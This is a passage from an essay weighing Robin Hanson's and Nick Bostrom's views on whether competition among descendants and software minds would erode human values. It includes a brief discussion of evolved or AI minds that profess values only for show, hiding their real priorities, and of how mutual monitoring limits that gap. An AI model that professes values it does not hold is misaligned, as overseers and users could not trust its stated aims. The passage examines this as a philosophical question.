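Hanson is less worried. He expects competition to keep changing his descendants' values, as it changed his ancestors', and he thinks modest changes are acceptable. For example, if most of our descendants communicated by text instead of speech, they might lose interest in music and enjoy other arts instead. He does not consider such a change terrible enough to justify the risks of putting one AI in charge of everything. He points out that competition has shaped life for four billion years, and he believes that most of the roughly hundred billion human lives so far were worth living.

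Bostrom argues that our own success is little evidence that success was likely, which weakens this appeal to history. Even if life had died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before anyone evolved who could think about the question, the people asking it would still find themselves on one of the planets where evolution had gone well. The argument weakens Hanson's claim about the quality of human lives less, because intelligent creatures could have evolved to be miserable and still been able to ask the question. But humans have not been able to copy themselves or hand over parts of their minds, so their lives are limited evidence about competing software.

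Hanson has also become more hopeful that evolved values would look familiar. He had predicted that our descendants would simply want more descendants. In *On Evolved Values*, he argued that even a strong world government would not prevent this, because the people who spread would be those who won its favour in order to have more descendants. He also asked altruists whether a good deed is worth doing if it leaves them with fewer descendants and so leads to fewer such deeds in the future.

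He partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*. A mind may know privately that it wants to spread, but it also has to win allies, and it declares values to show others which side it is on. Different alliances need different values to unite their members. Evolved minds might therefore profess many values, some of them much like ours.

This makes variety more likely, but the values might be only for show. Hanson adds that the more closely others can monitor a mind's decisions, the less its declared values can differ from its real priorities. AIs that could inspect one another might therefore have to either hold the values they professed or stop professing any except growth.

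Hanson complains that people who fear value change rarely explain which values they want to keep. They don't insist that future people like the same films, but they wouldn't be satisfied if only a desire for descendants survived. His complaint is fair, and much of what competition might change is probably no great loss. But in his example, the people who give up music still enjoy something else. In Bostrom's first scenario nobody enjoys anything, and even a very tolerant view of change gives no reason to accept that.
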